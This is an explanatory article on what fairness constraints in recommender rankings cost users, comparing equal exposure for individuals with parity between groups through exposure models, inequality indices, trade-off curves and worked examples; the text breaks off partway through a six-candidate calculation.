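# What equality between individuals costs users in ranked recommendations, compared with equality between groups

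## What a ranking distributes, and who can be made equal

A recommender system is software that selects items for a person from a large stock and ranks them, such as songs for a listener, flats for a tenant or applicants for an employer. People look mostly at the top of these lists, so the order determines both how useful a list is to its reader and how much attention each item gets. That attention matters a good deal when the item is a person looking for work. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have proposed rules that spread the attention, or the benefit to readers, more evenly. Some of these rules protect every individual, while others only require that the averages of groups match. Both kinds can make the lists less useful overall, but rules that protect individuals usually reduce usefulness more.

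*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) describes a website that shows employers six applicants for a software engineering job, three men and three women. The men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who run this search would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by score puts the men in the top three places. Their average score is only 0.03 higher than the women's, but under the usual assumptions about how attention drops down a list, the women get little more than half as much exposure.

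The website could require that all six applicants get the same exposure, or only that the three women get as much on average as the three men. Either way, some employers will see a slightly less relevant applicant first. How much do employers lose under each rule?

### Relevance, exposure and user utility

Most work on this question uses the position-based model. Each item j has a relevance r_ij to each user i, and each position in the list has a weight, which is the attention an item receives there. The weights never increase down the list. Singh and Joachims define a position's weight as the share of users who examine the item at that position, which a website can estimate by experiment. In their examples, they use a conventional formula, 1/log(1 + position). With base-2 logarithms, this gives 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second, 0.50 for the third and 0.36 for the sixth.

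An item's exposure to a user, e_ij, is the weight of the position it occupies in that user's list. Usunier, Do and Dohmatob (2022), in *Fast Online Ranking with Fairness of Exposure*, give the rest of the model in its cleanest form. The utility of user i is the relevance of each item times its exposure, summed over items:

U_i = Σ_j r_ij × e_ij

If we instead sum e_ij over users, we get the total exposure of item j. This total depends on every user's list, whereas a user's utility depends only on their own, so a website can't control exposure by ranking for each user separately.

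The model simplifies by assuming that attention depends only on an item's position, not on the items around it, and that relevance scores are known, when a real website has only estimates. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, notes that researchers also disagree on how to define exposure. But the model makes the conflict between users and items easy to see. If a less relevant item is above a more relevant one, swapping the two raises the user's utility by the gap in relevance times the gap in position weight. Repeating such swaps until none are left puts the list in descending order of relevance, which is the best order for the user. This is the Probability Ranking Principle, which, according to the review *Fair ranking* (2022), maximises expected user utility under a broad range of measures. When a fairness rule swaps a less relevant item above a more relevant one, the user's utility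 falls by the same product of the two gaps.

A single fixed list cannot give two applicants the same exposure, however alike they are, because only one of them can stand first. Singh and Joachims get round this with a lottery. The website draws an order at random for each employer, and what counts is the probability P_jk that applicant j lands in position k. An applicant's expected exposure is then

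e_j = Σ_k P_jk × v_k

where v_k is the weight of position k. The probabilities must add up to 1 for each applicant, who has to stand somewhere, and to 1 for each position, which holds one applicant. Expected utility is linear in these probabilities, and so are the fairness rules that Singh and Joachims consider, so a standard linear program can find the best lottery that satisfies a given rule. A classical theorem then turns the table of probabilities into a mixture of ordinary lists from which the website can draw. (To spare users confusion, Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the same order again.)

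*Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) instead evens out attention over a series of rankings, so an applicant who ranked too low in one list ranks higher in a later one. Both schemes achieve equality only on average or over time, and any single list may still be as unequal as before.

### The price of fairness

Total user utility is the sum of U_i over all users. The price of fairness is the share of it that a fairness requirement destroys:

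price of fairness = 1 − (highest total utility under the requirement) / (highest total utility without it)

Suppose two applicants have relevance 0.8 and 0.6 to every employer, and the two positions have weights of 1 and 0.63. Ranking the more relevant applicant first gives a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.63, or 1.18. If both must get equal exposure, each is ranked first half the time, for an expected exposure of 0.815, and utility falls to 1.14, which is about 3% lower.

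The term comes from a 2011 paper by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis on dividing scarce resources. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, restate it as this relative loss. Other papers use different definitions, so their numbers are hard to compare. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) defines the price as the largest relative loss over all possible instances, which can be close to 1 even if the loss is small on every data set collected so far. Singh and Joachims use "cost of fairness" for the plain difference in utility, which is 0.04 in the two-applicant example, where the relative loss is 3%.

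Rankings also differ in substance from the original setting. Cao and colleagues have in mind patients waiting for kidneys or airlines sharing air space, where the parties who receive the fair shares are also the ones whose utility is summed. On the job website, the applicants receive the fair shares and the employers bear the loss of utility.

### The item side and the user side

Equality among items means equal exposure. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, point out that total exposure is constant. Every list has the same positions with the same weights, so whatever exposure one item gains, others lose. Users are worse off because some exposure moves from more relevant items to less relevant ones.

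Equality among users concerns how well the lists serve each of them. An employer who wants a common skill may find ten good applicants on the first page, while an employer who wants a rare one may find only one. Total user utility, unlike total exposure, is not constant, and unless a rule ties the lists together, making the first employer's list worse does not improve the second's. A website could therefore make the two more equal by serving the first one badly, which Do and colleagues consider undesirable because nobody gains. Distribution among users becomes a real question once the rankings must also meet a requirement on the item side. Some users then have to accept less relevant items, and the website can choose whether those items go to a few users or are spread across all of them.

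The idea of merit also fits items better than users. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers often ask for outcomes in proportion to merit for items but rarely for users, probably because people readily think of items as having a quality or value. For users, researchers usually ask for the same quality of service for everybody, though there are exceptions, such as paying members who expect better recommendations.

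Some systems, such as dating sites, recommend people to one another, so each person is both user and item. This is called reciprocal recommendation. Do and colleagues then count two sources of utility for each person, the list the person receives and the lists in which the person appears. Hiring is closer to this case if applicants care which employers see them.

Whether a rule equalizes individuals or groups also depends on what counts as an individual. A seller on a shopping site may have forty products. Equal exposure for every seller is equality between individuals if the sellers are the individuals. If the products are, it is only equality between groups, since one product may take nearly all of its seller's exposure.

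### Three requirements called individual fairness

Taken literally, equality between individuals means the same outcome for everyone. Items get equal exposure regardless of relevance, and users get equal utility. Biega and colleagues call the item version equality of attention. They see a use for it when a website suspects that its relevance scores are biased but cannot correct them, or when relevance does not apply, as on a page listing the candidates in an election.

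For most rankings Biega and colleagues prefer exposure in proportion to merit, which they call equity of attention. Exposure divided by relevance must then be the same for every item:

e_a / r_a = e_b / r_b for all items a and b

When many users rank the same items, the usual measure of an item's merit is its relevance summed or averaged over all the users. In the two-applicant example, proportionality gives the stronger applicant an exposure of 0.93 and the weaker one 0.70. The stronger applicant is ranked first about 82% of the time, and the loss to users falls from about 3% to about 1%.

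Proportionality is not always possible. If the scores had been 0.9 and 0.5, the stronger applicant would be due an exposure of 1.05, more than the top position can provide. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) notes the opposite problem at the bottom of the list, where an item of almost no relevance must still be placed somewhere and so gets more exposure than it merits.

The third meaning is the oldest of the three in computer science, and it asks that similar people receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, developed it for classification, for instance for deciding which credit card offers to show to a visitor. They write the requirement as

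D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where d(x, y) is the distance between two people with respect to the task, M(x) gives the probabilities of the various outcomes for person x, and D is the distance between two such sets of probabilities. Two people who hardly differ must face nearly the same odds. Two people who differ a great deal may face quite different odds, but they need not, and a rule that treats everybody identically always passes. Sorting by relevance can easily fail. The third man and the first woman in the software example differ by 0.01 in relevance, and the drop in position weight between them is 0.07.

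To define d, someone has to decide how alike two people are for a given task, and Dwork and colleagues count justifying that measure among the hardest parts of their framework. Researchers on recommender systems have mostly avoided the problem. Wang and colleagues observe that studies usually use a trivial case in which all individuals get similar outcomes. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, finds that most measures of individual fairness compare everyone with everyone and leave similarity out. A paper may therefore cite Dwork and colleagues' idea of fairness but measure only how equal outcomes are across all individuals.

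That substitution is open to objection on the user side. A listener with few past plays or very narrow tastes may get weaker recommendations than a fan of chart hits without the system being unfair. *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and proposes a measure that brings similarity back. The measure multiplies the gap in recommendation quality between each pair of users by how similar the two are, then averages over the pairs, so a gap between very similar users counts for much more than one between users with little in common.

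What follows deals mainly with equal outcomes and merit-proportional outcomes, since these are the requirements for which researchers have calculated or measured the loss to users. "Individual-level equality" covers both. Few websites would require either one exactly, and most studies allow some inequality, which they measure with an index such as the standard deviation.

### Constraints on group averages

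A group-level constraint replaces the individual with an average. Divide the applicants into groups A and B, and let E_A and E_B be the average exposure of their members. The equal form of the constraint, which Singh and Joachims call demographic parity, is

E_A = E_B

The merit-proportional form brings in the average relevance of each group, R_A and R_B:

E_A / R_A = E_B / R_B

The second form answers an obvious objection to the first, that one group may have more relevant items to offer. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) makes this point about groups of authors. Singh and Joachims add a version for clicks, in which each group's average click rate must be proportional to its average relevance. The groups can be demographic, but they can also be news publishers or product makers.

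Other group rules count the members of each group instead of measuring exposure. Such a rule may require a minimum share of women in the top ten, for example, and some versions check the share at every position from the top down. *Fairness in Ranking* points out that under these stricter versions a group cannot make up for a shortfall higher in the list with places lower down, as it can under a rule about average exposure.

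Under a constraint on group averages, the website can still divide exposure within each group as it likes. The best man among the six applicants may get far more exposure than the third-best man, as long as the average for men equals the average for women. Singh and Joachims note that shrinking each group to a single member removes this freedom, because the group formulas then become the individual ones. Six applicants require five equations between individuals, while the rule for men and women requires only one.

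## How the trade-off between utility and inequality is measured

Rankings almost never satisfy five equations between six applicants exactly, so researchers need to measure how far a ranking falls short. They also need to compare that shortfall with total user utility, to see how much utility users lose with each step towards equality. Most of the measures come from economics, where they describe income inequality.

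### Four inequality indices

Suppose four people have outcomes of 2, 4, 6 and 8, which could be the exposure of four applicants or the utility of four users. Here x_i is the outcome of person i, n is the number of people and x̄ is the mean outcome, which is 5.

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

SD = √[ Σ_i (x_i − x̄)² / n ]

The squared distances are 9, 1, 1 and 9. They average 5, so the standard deviation is 2.24. It has the same units as the outcomes, so it doubles if everybody's outcome doubles. The other three indices are relative, so they would stay the same.

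The Gini index adds up the gaps between all pairs of people and scales the result by the mean:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2n²x̄)

The six pairs differ by 20 in all, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so G = 40/160 = 0.25. The index is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person out of many has everything. A score of 0 may be impossible, though. A website that shows ten items to each of five users has only 50 places to fill, so if it stocks 1,000 items, at least 950 stay hidden and the Gini index of exposure cannot fall below 0.95. Rampisela lists unreachable scores as a common flaw of fairness measures, along with formulas that sometimes divide by zero.

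The Atkinson index has a parameter ε, which sets how much the worse-off count:

A_ε = 1 − [ Σ_i x_i^(1−ε) / n ]^(1/(1−ε)) / x̄

At ε = 1, the formula becomes one minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary mean. The geometric mean of the four outcomes is 4.43, so the index is 0.115. Someone this concerned for the worse-off would accept 4.43 for everyone in place of the actual outcomes, giving up 11.5% of the total to have the rest shared equally. At ε = 2, the index rises to 0.23.

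The generalised entropy indices are a family with a parameter α:

GE_α = Σ_i [ (x_i/x̄)^α − 1 ] / (nα(α − 1))

At α = 2, the generalized entropy index (GE_2) reduces to SD²/(2x̄²), which here is 5/50, or 0.10. Computer scientists often use Jain's index, which converts GE_2 to 1/(1 + 2GE_2), so higher values mean more equality. Here it is 0.83.

### Inequality between groups and within them

The generalised entropy indices divide exactly into a part between groups and a part within them. For α = 2, with n_g people in group g, a group mean of x̄_g and a standard deviation of SD_g inside the group, the division is

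GE_2 = Σ_g (n_g/n)(x̄_g − x̄)² / (2x̄²) + Σ_g (n_g/n) SD_g² / (2x̄²)

The first sum is the inequality that would remain if every member of a group had the group's average. The second is the inequality among members of the same group.

If the two men have outcomes of 6 and 8 and the two women 2 and 4, the group means are 7 and 3, so the between-group part is 4/50 = 0.08 and the within-group part is 1/50 = 0.02. If the men instead have 2 and 8 and the women 4 and 6, both means are 5, the between-group part is zero, and all 0.10 of the inequality is within groups. A constraint on group averages removes the between-group part but does not limit the within-group part, so the website in the second case already complies, although one man has four times the exposure of the other. Inequality between individuals is the sum of the two parts, and neither can be negative, so inequality between groups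 never exceeds it.

The between-group and within-group parts of the Gini index add up to the total only when the groups' ranges of values do not overlap. In the second case, the between-group part is 0 and the within-group part is 0.10, so 0.15 of the total 0.25 belongs to neither. An analyst measuring how much inequality a group constraint could remove should therefore use a generalised entropy index. The Atkinson index at ε = 1 also works, after taking logarithms.

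### Lorenz curves and levelling down

An index reduces a distribution to one number, while a Lorenz curve shows the whole distribution. The curve ranks people from worst-off to best-off and plots the share of the total held by the bottom quarter, the bottom half, and so on. Perfect equality gives a straight diagonal, and the Gini index is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. A generalised Lorenz curve plots the running total instead of the share.

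The table shows three ways of serving the same four users.

| Utilities | Total | Gini index | Lorenz curve | Generalised Lorenz curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 20 | 0.25 | 10%, 30%, 60%, 100% | 2, 6, 12, 20 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 18 | 0.14 | 17%, 39%, 67%, 100% | 3, 7, 12, 18 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 0 | 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 2, 4, 6, 8 |

In the last row, which shows levelling down, three users have lost utility and the worst-off user has gained nothing. Yet this row scores best of the three on both the Gini index and the Lorenz curve. Both measures divide by total utility, so they do not reflect how sharply the total has fallen. The generalised Lorenz curve does show the fall, because it starts at the same point as the first row's curve and then stays below it.

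In the second row, the worst-off user gains 1 but the total falls by 2, so the generalised curves of the first two rows cross. Choosing between these rows means deciding whether the worst-off user's gain is worth the loss in the total.

Do and colleagues base their definition of fairness on this distinction. They call a ranking Lorenz-efficient if no other ranking raises the generalised Lorenz curve of users or of items at some point without lowering either curve anywhere. They also proved that the usual alternative, subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from total utility, can drive everybody's utility to zero as that multiple grows. Such a case exists in reciprocal recommendation for any number of people from five upwards.

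For item exposure, Lorenz curves and generalised Lorenz curves carry the same information because total exposure is fixed. *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022) points out that this no longer holds when exposure is divided by merit, since the sum of those ratios can vary. Do and colleagues also constructed a family of problems in which penalising departures from merit-proportional exposure lowers the generalised curves of both users and items. In the limit, total user utility is five sixths of what a better method achieves.

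### Drawing a trade-off curve

A trade-off curve shows the highest total utility attainable at each level of inequality. To draw one, a researcher picks an objective with an adjustable setting, finds the rankings that maximize it at many values of that setting, and plots the results with inequality on one axis and total utility on the other. Researchers also call the curve a Pareto frontier, which means that no result on it can be improved on one axis without getting worse on the other.

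Researchers use three kinds of objective. A penalty method maximises total utility minus a weight β times an inequality index. A hard constraint caps the index. A welfare function adds up individual utilities after a transformation that makes gains to the worse-off count for more. Researchers vary β, the cap or the welfare function's parameters.

The two applicants with relevance 0.8 and 0.6, and positions worth 1 and 0.63, make a small example. Let q be the probability that the stronger applicant comes first, somewhere between one half and one. An employer's utility is then 1.104 + 0.074q, and the standard deviation of the two exposures is 0.37(q − 0.5). Eliminating q gives the trade-off curve:

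utility = 1.141 + 0.2 × SD

The trade-off curve is a straight line that rises from a utility of 1.141 at equal exposure to 1.178 for the sorted list, and its slope is the gap in relevance. Capping the standard deviation at 0.1 gives a utility of 1.161. The penalty method cannot single out this point, because the sorted list is best for any β below 0.2, exact equality is best for any β above 0.2, and every point on the line is equally good at 0.2. Penalising the square of the standard deviation avoids this jump, so a gap in a published curve may come from the objective rather than the data.

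Two methods can be compared only at the same level of inequality or of utility. If one method loses 2% of utility and another loses 5%, the second may have reduced inequality more. Each method can therefore be drawn as a curve of utility against inequality. If one curve is higher throughout, its method is better by the inequality index used. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much inequality the website's operators will accept.

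### A welfare function and its optimisation

The welfare function of Do and colleagues covers users and items together:

W = (1 − λ) Σ_i ψ(U_i, α₁) + λ Σ_j ψ(e_j, α₂)

Here U_i is the utility of user i and e_j is the total exposure of item j. The transformation ψ(x, α) is x^α when α is positive, log x when α is zero, and −x^α when α is negative. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of items relative to users. The parameter α₁ sets how strongly the function favours the worse-off users, and α₂ sets how strongly it favours the least exposed items.

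At α = 1, every unit of utility counts the same. At α = 0, raising someone from 2 to 3 adds 3.4 times as much welfare as raising someone from 8 to 9, and at α = −2 it adds about 42 times as much. As α falls without limit, the function approaches a rule that puts the worst-off person first, then the next worst-off, and so on. In the first two rows of the table, 2, 4, 6, 8 has slightly higher welfare at α = 0, while 3, 4, 5, 6 has higher welfare at α = −2. The row 2, 2, 2, 2 has lower welfare than both at every α, because ψ always increases with utility. Do and colleagues proved that every ranking that maximises W is Lorenz-efficient as long as both α values are below 1 and both sides have some weight.

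Do and Usunier show that a sum of separately transformed utilities cannot in general reach every Lorenz-efficient ranking. They instead use generalised Gini welfare functions, which order people from worst-off to best-off, multiply each person's utility by a weight that depends on their position, and add the results. With weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the utilities 2, 4, 6, 8 and 3, 4, 5, 6 both score 10. A website can reach every Lorenz-efficient ranking by changing the weights, and can state its aim directly, such as improving the lists of the worst-served tenth of users.

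Maximising any of these functions looks forbidding, because an item's exposure depends on every user's list. For 1,900 users and 2,500 items, a table of the probability of every item in every position for every user has about 12 billion entries. Do and colleagues avoid the table with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method from the 1950s that replaces a curved objective with a series of straight-line approximations. In outline it works like this:

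1. Sort each user's list by relevance.
2. Compute every user's utility and every item's total exposure.
3. Give item j a new score for user i, (1 − λ)ψ′(U_i)r_ij + λψ′(e_j), where ψ′ is the slope of ψ, or the welfare that one more unit would add.
4. Sort each user's items by the new score.
5. Mix the new lists into the existing lottery with a weight of 2/(t + 2) at round t, and return to step 2.

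The new score is the item's relevance plus a bonus that grows as the item's exposure shrinks. One sort per user is enough because the approximate objective is a sum of scores times position weights. The swapping argument that justifies sorting by relevance therefore applies, since it works for any fixed scores. The shortfall from the best possible welfare shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The method also keeps the lists it has mixed, so the website can draw from them directly.

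The weights in Do and Usunier's functions depend on the order of people, so the slope jumps whenever two people change places. Do and Usunier add a step that smooths out these jumps, and they reduce the smoothing over successive rounds.

### An exact geometric method

When the same items compete repeatedly for the same query, the whole trade-off curve can be computed exactly with the method in *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (Kletti, Renders and Loiseau, 2022). It represents the exposures of n items as a point in n-dimensional space. Each ranking is one point, and the lotteries over rankings fill the solid that has these points as its corners, called the expohedron. For two items it is a line segment, and for three it is a flat hexagon.

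A set of exposures is feasible if and only if, when the exposures and the position weights are each sorted in increasing order, every running total of the exposures is at least the corresponding running total of the weights, and the final totals are equal. This means that the generalised Lorenz curve of the exposures lies on or above that of the position weights and ends at the same point.

The decision-maker chooses a target exposure for each item, either equal or proportional to merit. Unfairness is the straight-line distance from the target. For an equal target, this is the standard deviation of the exposures times √n. If a merit-proportional target lies outside the solid, Kletti and colleagues blend it with equal exposure until it fits. Utility rises fastest in the direction of the relevance scores, so the best path starts at the target and follows that direction to the surface of the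 solid. It then continues along the surface, staying as close to that direction as possible, until it reaches the corner that represents the list sorted by relevance.

For three items with relevance 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and position weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, equal exposure is 0.71 each, and the total utility is 1.278. From there, the entire trade-off follows two straight segments in the solid. The first segment moves exposure from the third item to the first until the exposures are 0.92, 0.71 and 0.50 and utility is 1.404. The third item is then always last and cannot lose any more exposure, so the second segment moves exposure from the second item to the first. It ends at the sorted list, with a utility of 1.428.

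With n items the path has at most n − 1 segments, and the running time grows roughly as n² log n. On 795 web-search queries, Kletti and colleagues computed the full curve in 0.02 seconds per query on average. Linear programming took 2.1 seconds to find only the fully fair end of the curve, and quadratic programming took 15 seconds to trace the rest. For 100 items, turning a point into actual lists takes at most 100 different lists, while the older decomposition may need up to 9,802.

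Kletti and colleagues also recommend that websites space lists evenly instead of drawing them at random. If two lists should each appear half the time, ten coin flips give an even split only about a quarter of the time, whereas alternating the lists always does. In their tests, even spacing brought exposures to the target sooner. Their method's main restriction is that it treats each query separately, so it does not cover cases where an item's exposure adds up over many users with different tastes. The Frank–Wolfe method is suited to those cases.

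A later version for groups is harder to compute, even though a group constraint lowers utility less. *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a target for group exposure fixes only each group's total, so a slice of the solid satisfies it. The path has to start at the point in that slice with the highest utility. Suppose the first of the three items forms one group and the other two form another. Equal average exposure still gives the first item 0.71, but the second can now have 0.92 and the third 0.50, for a utility of 1.341. The price of fairness is 6% under this group rule, compared with 10.5% under equal exposure for each item.

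At every bend in its path from the starting point, the exact group method has to check which neighbouring face of the expohedron offers the best exchange of fairness for utility. The number of faces the path will cross isn't known in advance, and the running time grew so quickly that Mai and colleagues used this method only on small artificial problems. For larger problems, they solve for a few points of the curve exactly and join them with arcs on the sphere on which all the expohedron's corners lie. On the web-search data this took between 0.6 and 1 second per query, compared with 4.5 seconds for quadratic programming, and the approximation approached the true curve as they added exact points.

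### When the index decides the winner

Two indices can rank outcomes differently by equality, even when the totals are the same. Suppose four items share an exposure of 20, split either as 4, 4, 4 and 8 or as 3.4, 3.4, 6.6 and 6.6. The Gini index is lower for the first split, at 0.15 against 0.16. The standard deviation is lower for the second, at 1.60 against 1.73, because squaring gives more weight to the large deviation of the item with 8. A sum of logarithms, which is the welfare function at α = 0, ranks the two splits in the same order as the Gini index.

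The choice of inequality measure can also change which method performs best. On listening records from the music service Last.fm, Do and colleagues found that their welfare function gave users the most utility at every Gini index of 0.5 or lower. When they measured inequality by the standard deviation, the equal-exposure penalty did best. That penalty maximises total utility minus a multiple of the standard deviation, so no method can achieve a better trade-off by that measure. Results from a single index may therefore mostly reflect which method was designed for it.

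Do and Usunier observe that the Gini index was routinely used to measure inequality in item exposure, although no algorithm could optimise general trade-offs between it and user utility. The standard deviation was easier to optimise, which helps explain why researchers optimised it instead. Do and Usunier's method optimises the Gini index directly, and by that measure it achieved better trade-offs than the earlier methods they tested.

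Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Accuracy-Fairness Trade-offs in Re-ranking through Elasticity in Economics*, respond to the problem by using a whole family of indices. They study groups of items, such as the games of one publisher, and reorder lists that a recommender has already produced. If s_g is the share of total utility that goes to group g, their family is

f(t) = sign(1 − t) × ( Σ_g s_g^(1−t) )^(1/t)

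For two groups with shares of 25% and 75%, f is 1.6 at t = −1, where it corresponds to Jain's index, and 1.75 as t approaches 0, where it corresponds to entropy. Equal shares give 2 in both cases. Plotting f against t gives a curve for each method, and the area under the curve summarises performance over many indices.

Xu and colleagues interpret t through an analogy with a sales tax. A tax on sellers falls partly on buyers, and how much depends on elasticity, which is how strongly demand responds to price. A fairness requirement on item groups likewise falls partly on users, as a loss of accuracy. Here elasticity means how much one group's utility responds to a change in another's. If one group has three times the utility of another, optimising Jain's index makes the next item from the poorer group count three times as much, and an index with a larger |t| raises that factor to 3^|t|. The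 analogy is loose because economists estimate elasticity from how buyers behave, whereas Xu and colleagues calculate it from the chosen index and the groups' current shares. They also note that ranking is the simpler, static case.

Xu and colleagues compare methods at equal accuracy, tuning each to about 99% of the maximum and arguing that platforms can tolerate a 1% loss. The accuracy measure, NDCG, is a user's utility under logarithmic position weights divided by its highest possible value, so 99% corresponds to a price of fairness of about 1%. For lists of ten games from the Steam store, with 43 publisher groups, one earlier method was good at helping poor groups but weak at restraining rich ones, and another was the reverse, a difference that would not have been visible with a single index. Their own method, ElasticRank, scored best across the family of indices and kept 99.5% of NDCG.

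Methods designed for individual items did poorly when inequality was measured between groups. In lists of five from Amazon's digital music data, one method preserved accuracy but left the groups very unequal. Another, TaxRank, made the groups much more equal but reduced NDCG by 29%. However, Xu and colleagues drew only one list from TaxRank's probability distribution over lists, whereas the original evaluation sampled repeatedly.

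### Distance from the frontier

Comparing curves for many systems is laborious, so researchers have tried to combine relevance and fairness in one score. Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*, collected the existing joint measures for individual items and found that most correlate weakly with one another and sometimes conflict. Scores from many of the measures also cluster at the low end of the scale, where differences between systems are hard to see.

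In *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) instead measure how far a system is from the Pareto frontier, the set of best attainable combinations of fairness and relevance. In their example, system A is the fairest, system B is the most relevant, and system C does reasonably well on both. A plain average of the two scores ranks A first, with 0.55 against 0.50 for C. But C is closest to the middle of the frontier, at a distance of 0.38 against 0.58 for both A and B.

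To build the frontier, a program first fills each user's list with items the user is known to have liked in held-out test data, favouring those with less exposure. Then it repeatedly replaces the most recommended item in somebody's list with one that few or no users have been shown, recording relevance and fairness after each change. It stops when exposure is as even as the number of places in the lists allows. The researcher picks a reference point on the frontier, normally the midpoint, and scores each system by its straight-line distance from that point.

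*Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliable this procedure is. The program works greedily, one swap at a time, so it might miss the true frontier. Checking every possibility is infeasible at full size, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten jokes out of 100 for a single user. Rampisela and colleagues therefore checked samples of two to five users. On each of six data sets, the program found the exact frontier in at least 93 of 100 samples and was usually close in the rest. This is encouraging but does not rule out larger errors on full-sized data.

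The comparison covered 16 systems on each of six data sets: four recommenders, each used alone and with three methods of reordering for fairness. No system was best on both relevance and fairness in any data set. Ranking systems by a plain average of the two scores gave a different winner from the distance measure in 29% of comparisons, and in 74% with artificial systems whose relevance ranged from zero to the maximum. The average tended to follow whichever score varied more between systems, which was usually fairness on real data.

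If researchers add the horizontal and vertical gaps instead of measuring in a straight line, the distance measure ranks systems exactly as the plain average does. Moving the reference point towards relevance or fairness reordered the systems on some data sets but made little difference on others.

On two data sets, of short videos and of jokes, the frontier came close to perfect relevance and perfect fairness at the same time for most pairs of measures. Rampisela and colleagues conclude that fair recommendations need not sacrifice relevance. But the result is partly due to the data, because at least half of the users had no more than six relevant items in the test data. With ten places to fill, the program could use the spare ones to even out exposure with almost no loss of relevance.

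Computing the frontier also requires knowing what each user will turn out to like, and no working system has that information. On the short-video data, the best recommender had an NDCG of 0.04, while the frontier came close to 1. Most of that gap comes from failing to predict what users want. The measure can be used to rank competing systems, but estimating how much utility a particular website would lose by being fairer requires a curve built from that website's own relevance estimates, like the curves of Do and colleagues or Kletti and colleagues.

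## Theory: why equality for individuals costs at least as much

If a job website gives every applicant the same exposure, then men and women get the same average exposure, as do any other groups. But group averages can also match when exposure is very uneven within each group. So every ranking that meets the individual requirement also meets the group requirement, while many rankings meet only the group requirement.

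The group rule allows every ranking that the individual rule allows, and others as well. The best ranking for users under the group rule is therefore at least as good as the best under the individual rule, so users lose at least as much from equality between individuals as from equality between groups.

The same holds when exposure is proportional to merit. If every item's exposure is k times its relevance, with the same k for all items, then every group's average exposure is k times its average relevance, as the group rule requires.

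This argument requires few assumptions, and it does not depend on the position-based model. It holds for single lists and for lotteries, for items' exposure and for users' utility, and for groups that overlap, such as women and people over fifty. But it shows only that users lose at least as much under equality for individuals as under equality between groups. The two losses may be equal, close together or far apart.

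### The two rules as equations

The linear program of Singh and Joachims shows how the two requirements are nested. It chooses the lottery's probabilities P_jk, 36 of them for six candidates, to maximise

Σ_j Σ_k r_j × P_jk × v_k

where r_j is the relevance of candidate j and v_k the weight of position k. Each fairness rule adds one or more equations of the form

Σ_j Σ_k f_j × P_jk × v_k = 0

For equal average exposure between groups A and B, f_j is 1/n_A for members of A and −1/n_B for members of B, where n_A and n_B are the group sizes. Dividing each group's value of f_j by that group's average relevance gives the merit-proportional rule.

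With groups of one, the program has five such equations for six candidates. The single equation for A and B follows from those five, so the individual program is the group program with extra restrictions. Extra restrictions can lower the maximum or leave it unchanged, but they cannot raise it. Singh and Joachims also mention a middle course of adding equations for further attributes such as race, disability and national origin.

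Singh and Joachims's rule for clicks requires click rates to be proportional to relevance. A candidate's click rate is exposure times relevance, so if the rule is applied to each individual, relevance cancels out and every candidate must get the same exposure. They doubt that the individual version makes sense, since it amounts to ranking people at random.

### Six candidates

Let group A have three candidates with relevance 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and group B three with 0.60, 0.55 and 0.45. The position weights are 1/ln(1 + position), as in Singh and Joachims' own calculations, which gives 1.443, 0.910, 0.721, 0.621, 0.558 and 0.514. (These are the base-2 weights multiplied by 1.443, so the choice of logarithm does not affect any percentage.)

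The table shows each candidate's exposure in the sorted list and in the best lottery under each of four rules.

| Candidate (relevance) | Sorted list | Equal between groups | Equal for individuals | Merit-proportional between groups | Merit-proportional for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (0.90) | 1.443 | 1.249 | 0.795 | 1.443 | 1.073 |
| A2 (0.80) | 0.910 | 0.621 | 0.795 | 0.860 | 0.954 |
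| A3 (0.70) | 0.721 | 0.514 | 0.795 | 0.558 | 0.834 |
| B1 (0.60) | 0.621 | 1.104 | 0.795 | 0.772 | 0.715 |
| B2 (0.55) | 0.558 | 0.721 | 0.795 | 0.621 | 0.656 |
| B3 (0.45) | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.795 | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| Utility | 3.443 | 3.291 | 3.178 | 3.413 | 3.343 |
| Price of fairness | 0 | 4.4% | 7.7% | 0.9% | 2.9% |

The six weights add up to 4.768, so under equal exposure for individuals, each of the six gets an exposure of 0.795. Their relevances add up to 4.00, so utility is 4.00 times that exposure, or 3.178.

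The group rule takes more work. In the sorted list, group A has a total exposure of 3.074 and group B has 1.693. Each should have 2.384, so 0.690 has to move from A to B. Moving one unit of exposure between two candidates costs the gap in their relevance, and the website does best by starting with the smallest gaps:

1. Swapping A3 with B1 moves 0.100 at a gap of 0.10.
2. Swapping A3 with B2 moves 0.063 at a gap of 0.15.
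3. Swapping A2 with B1 moves 0.189 at a gap of 0.20.
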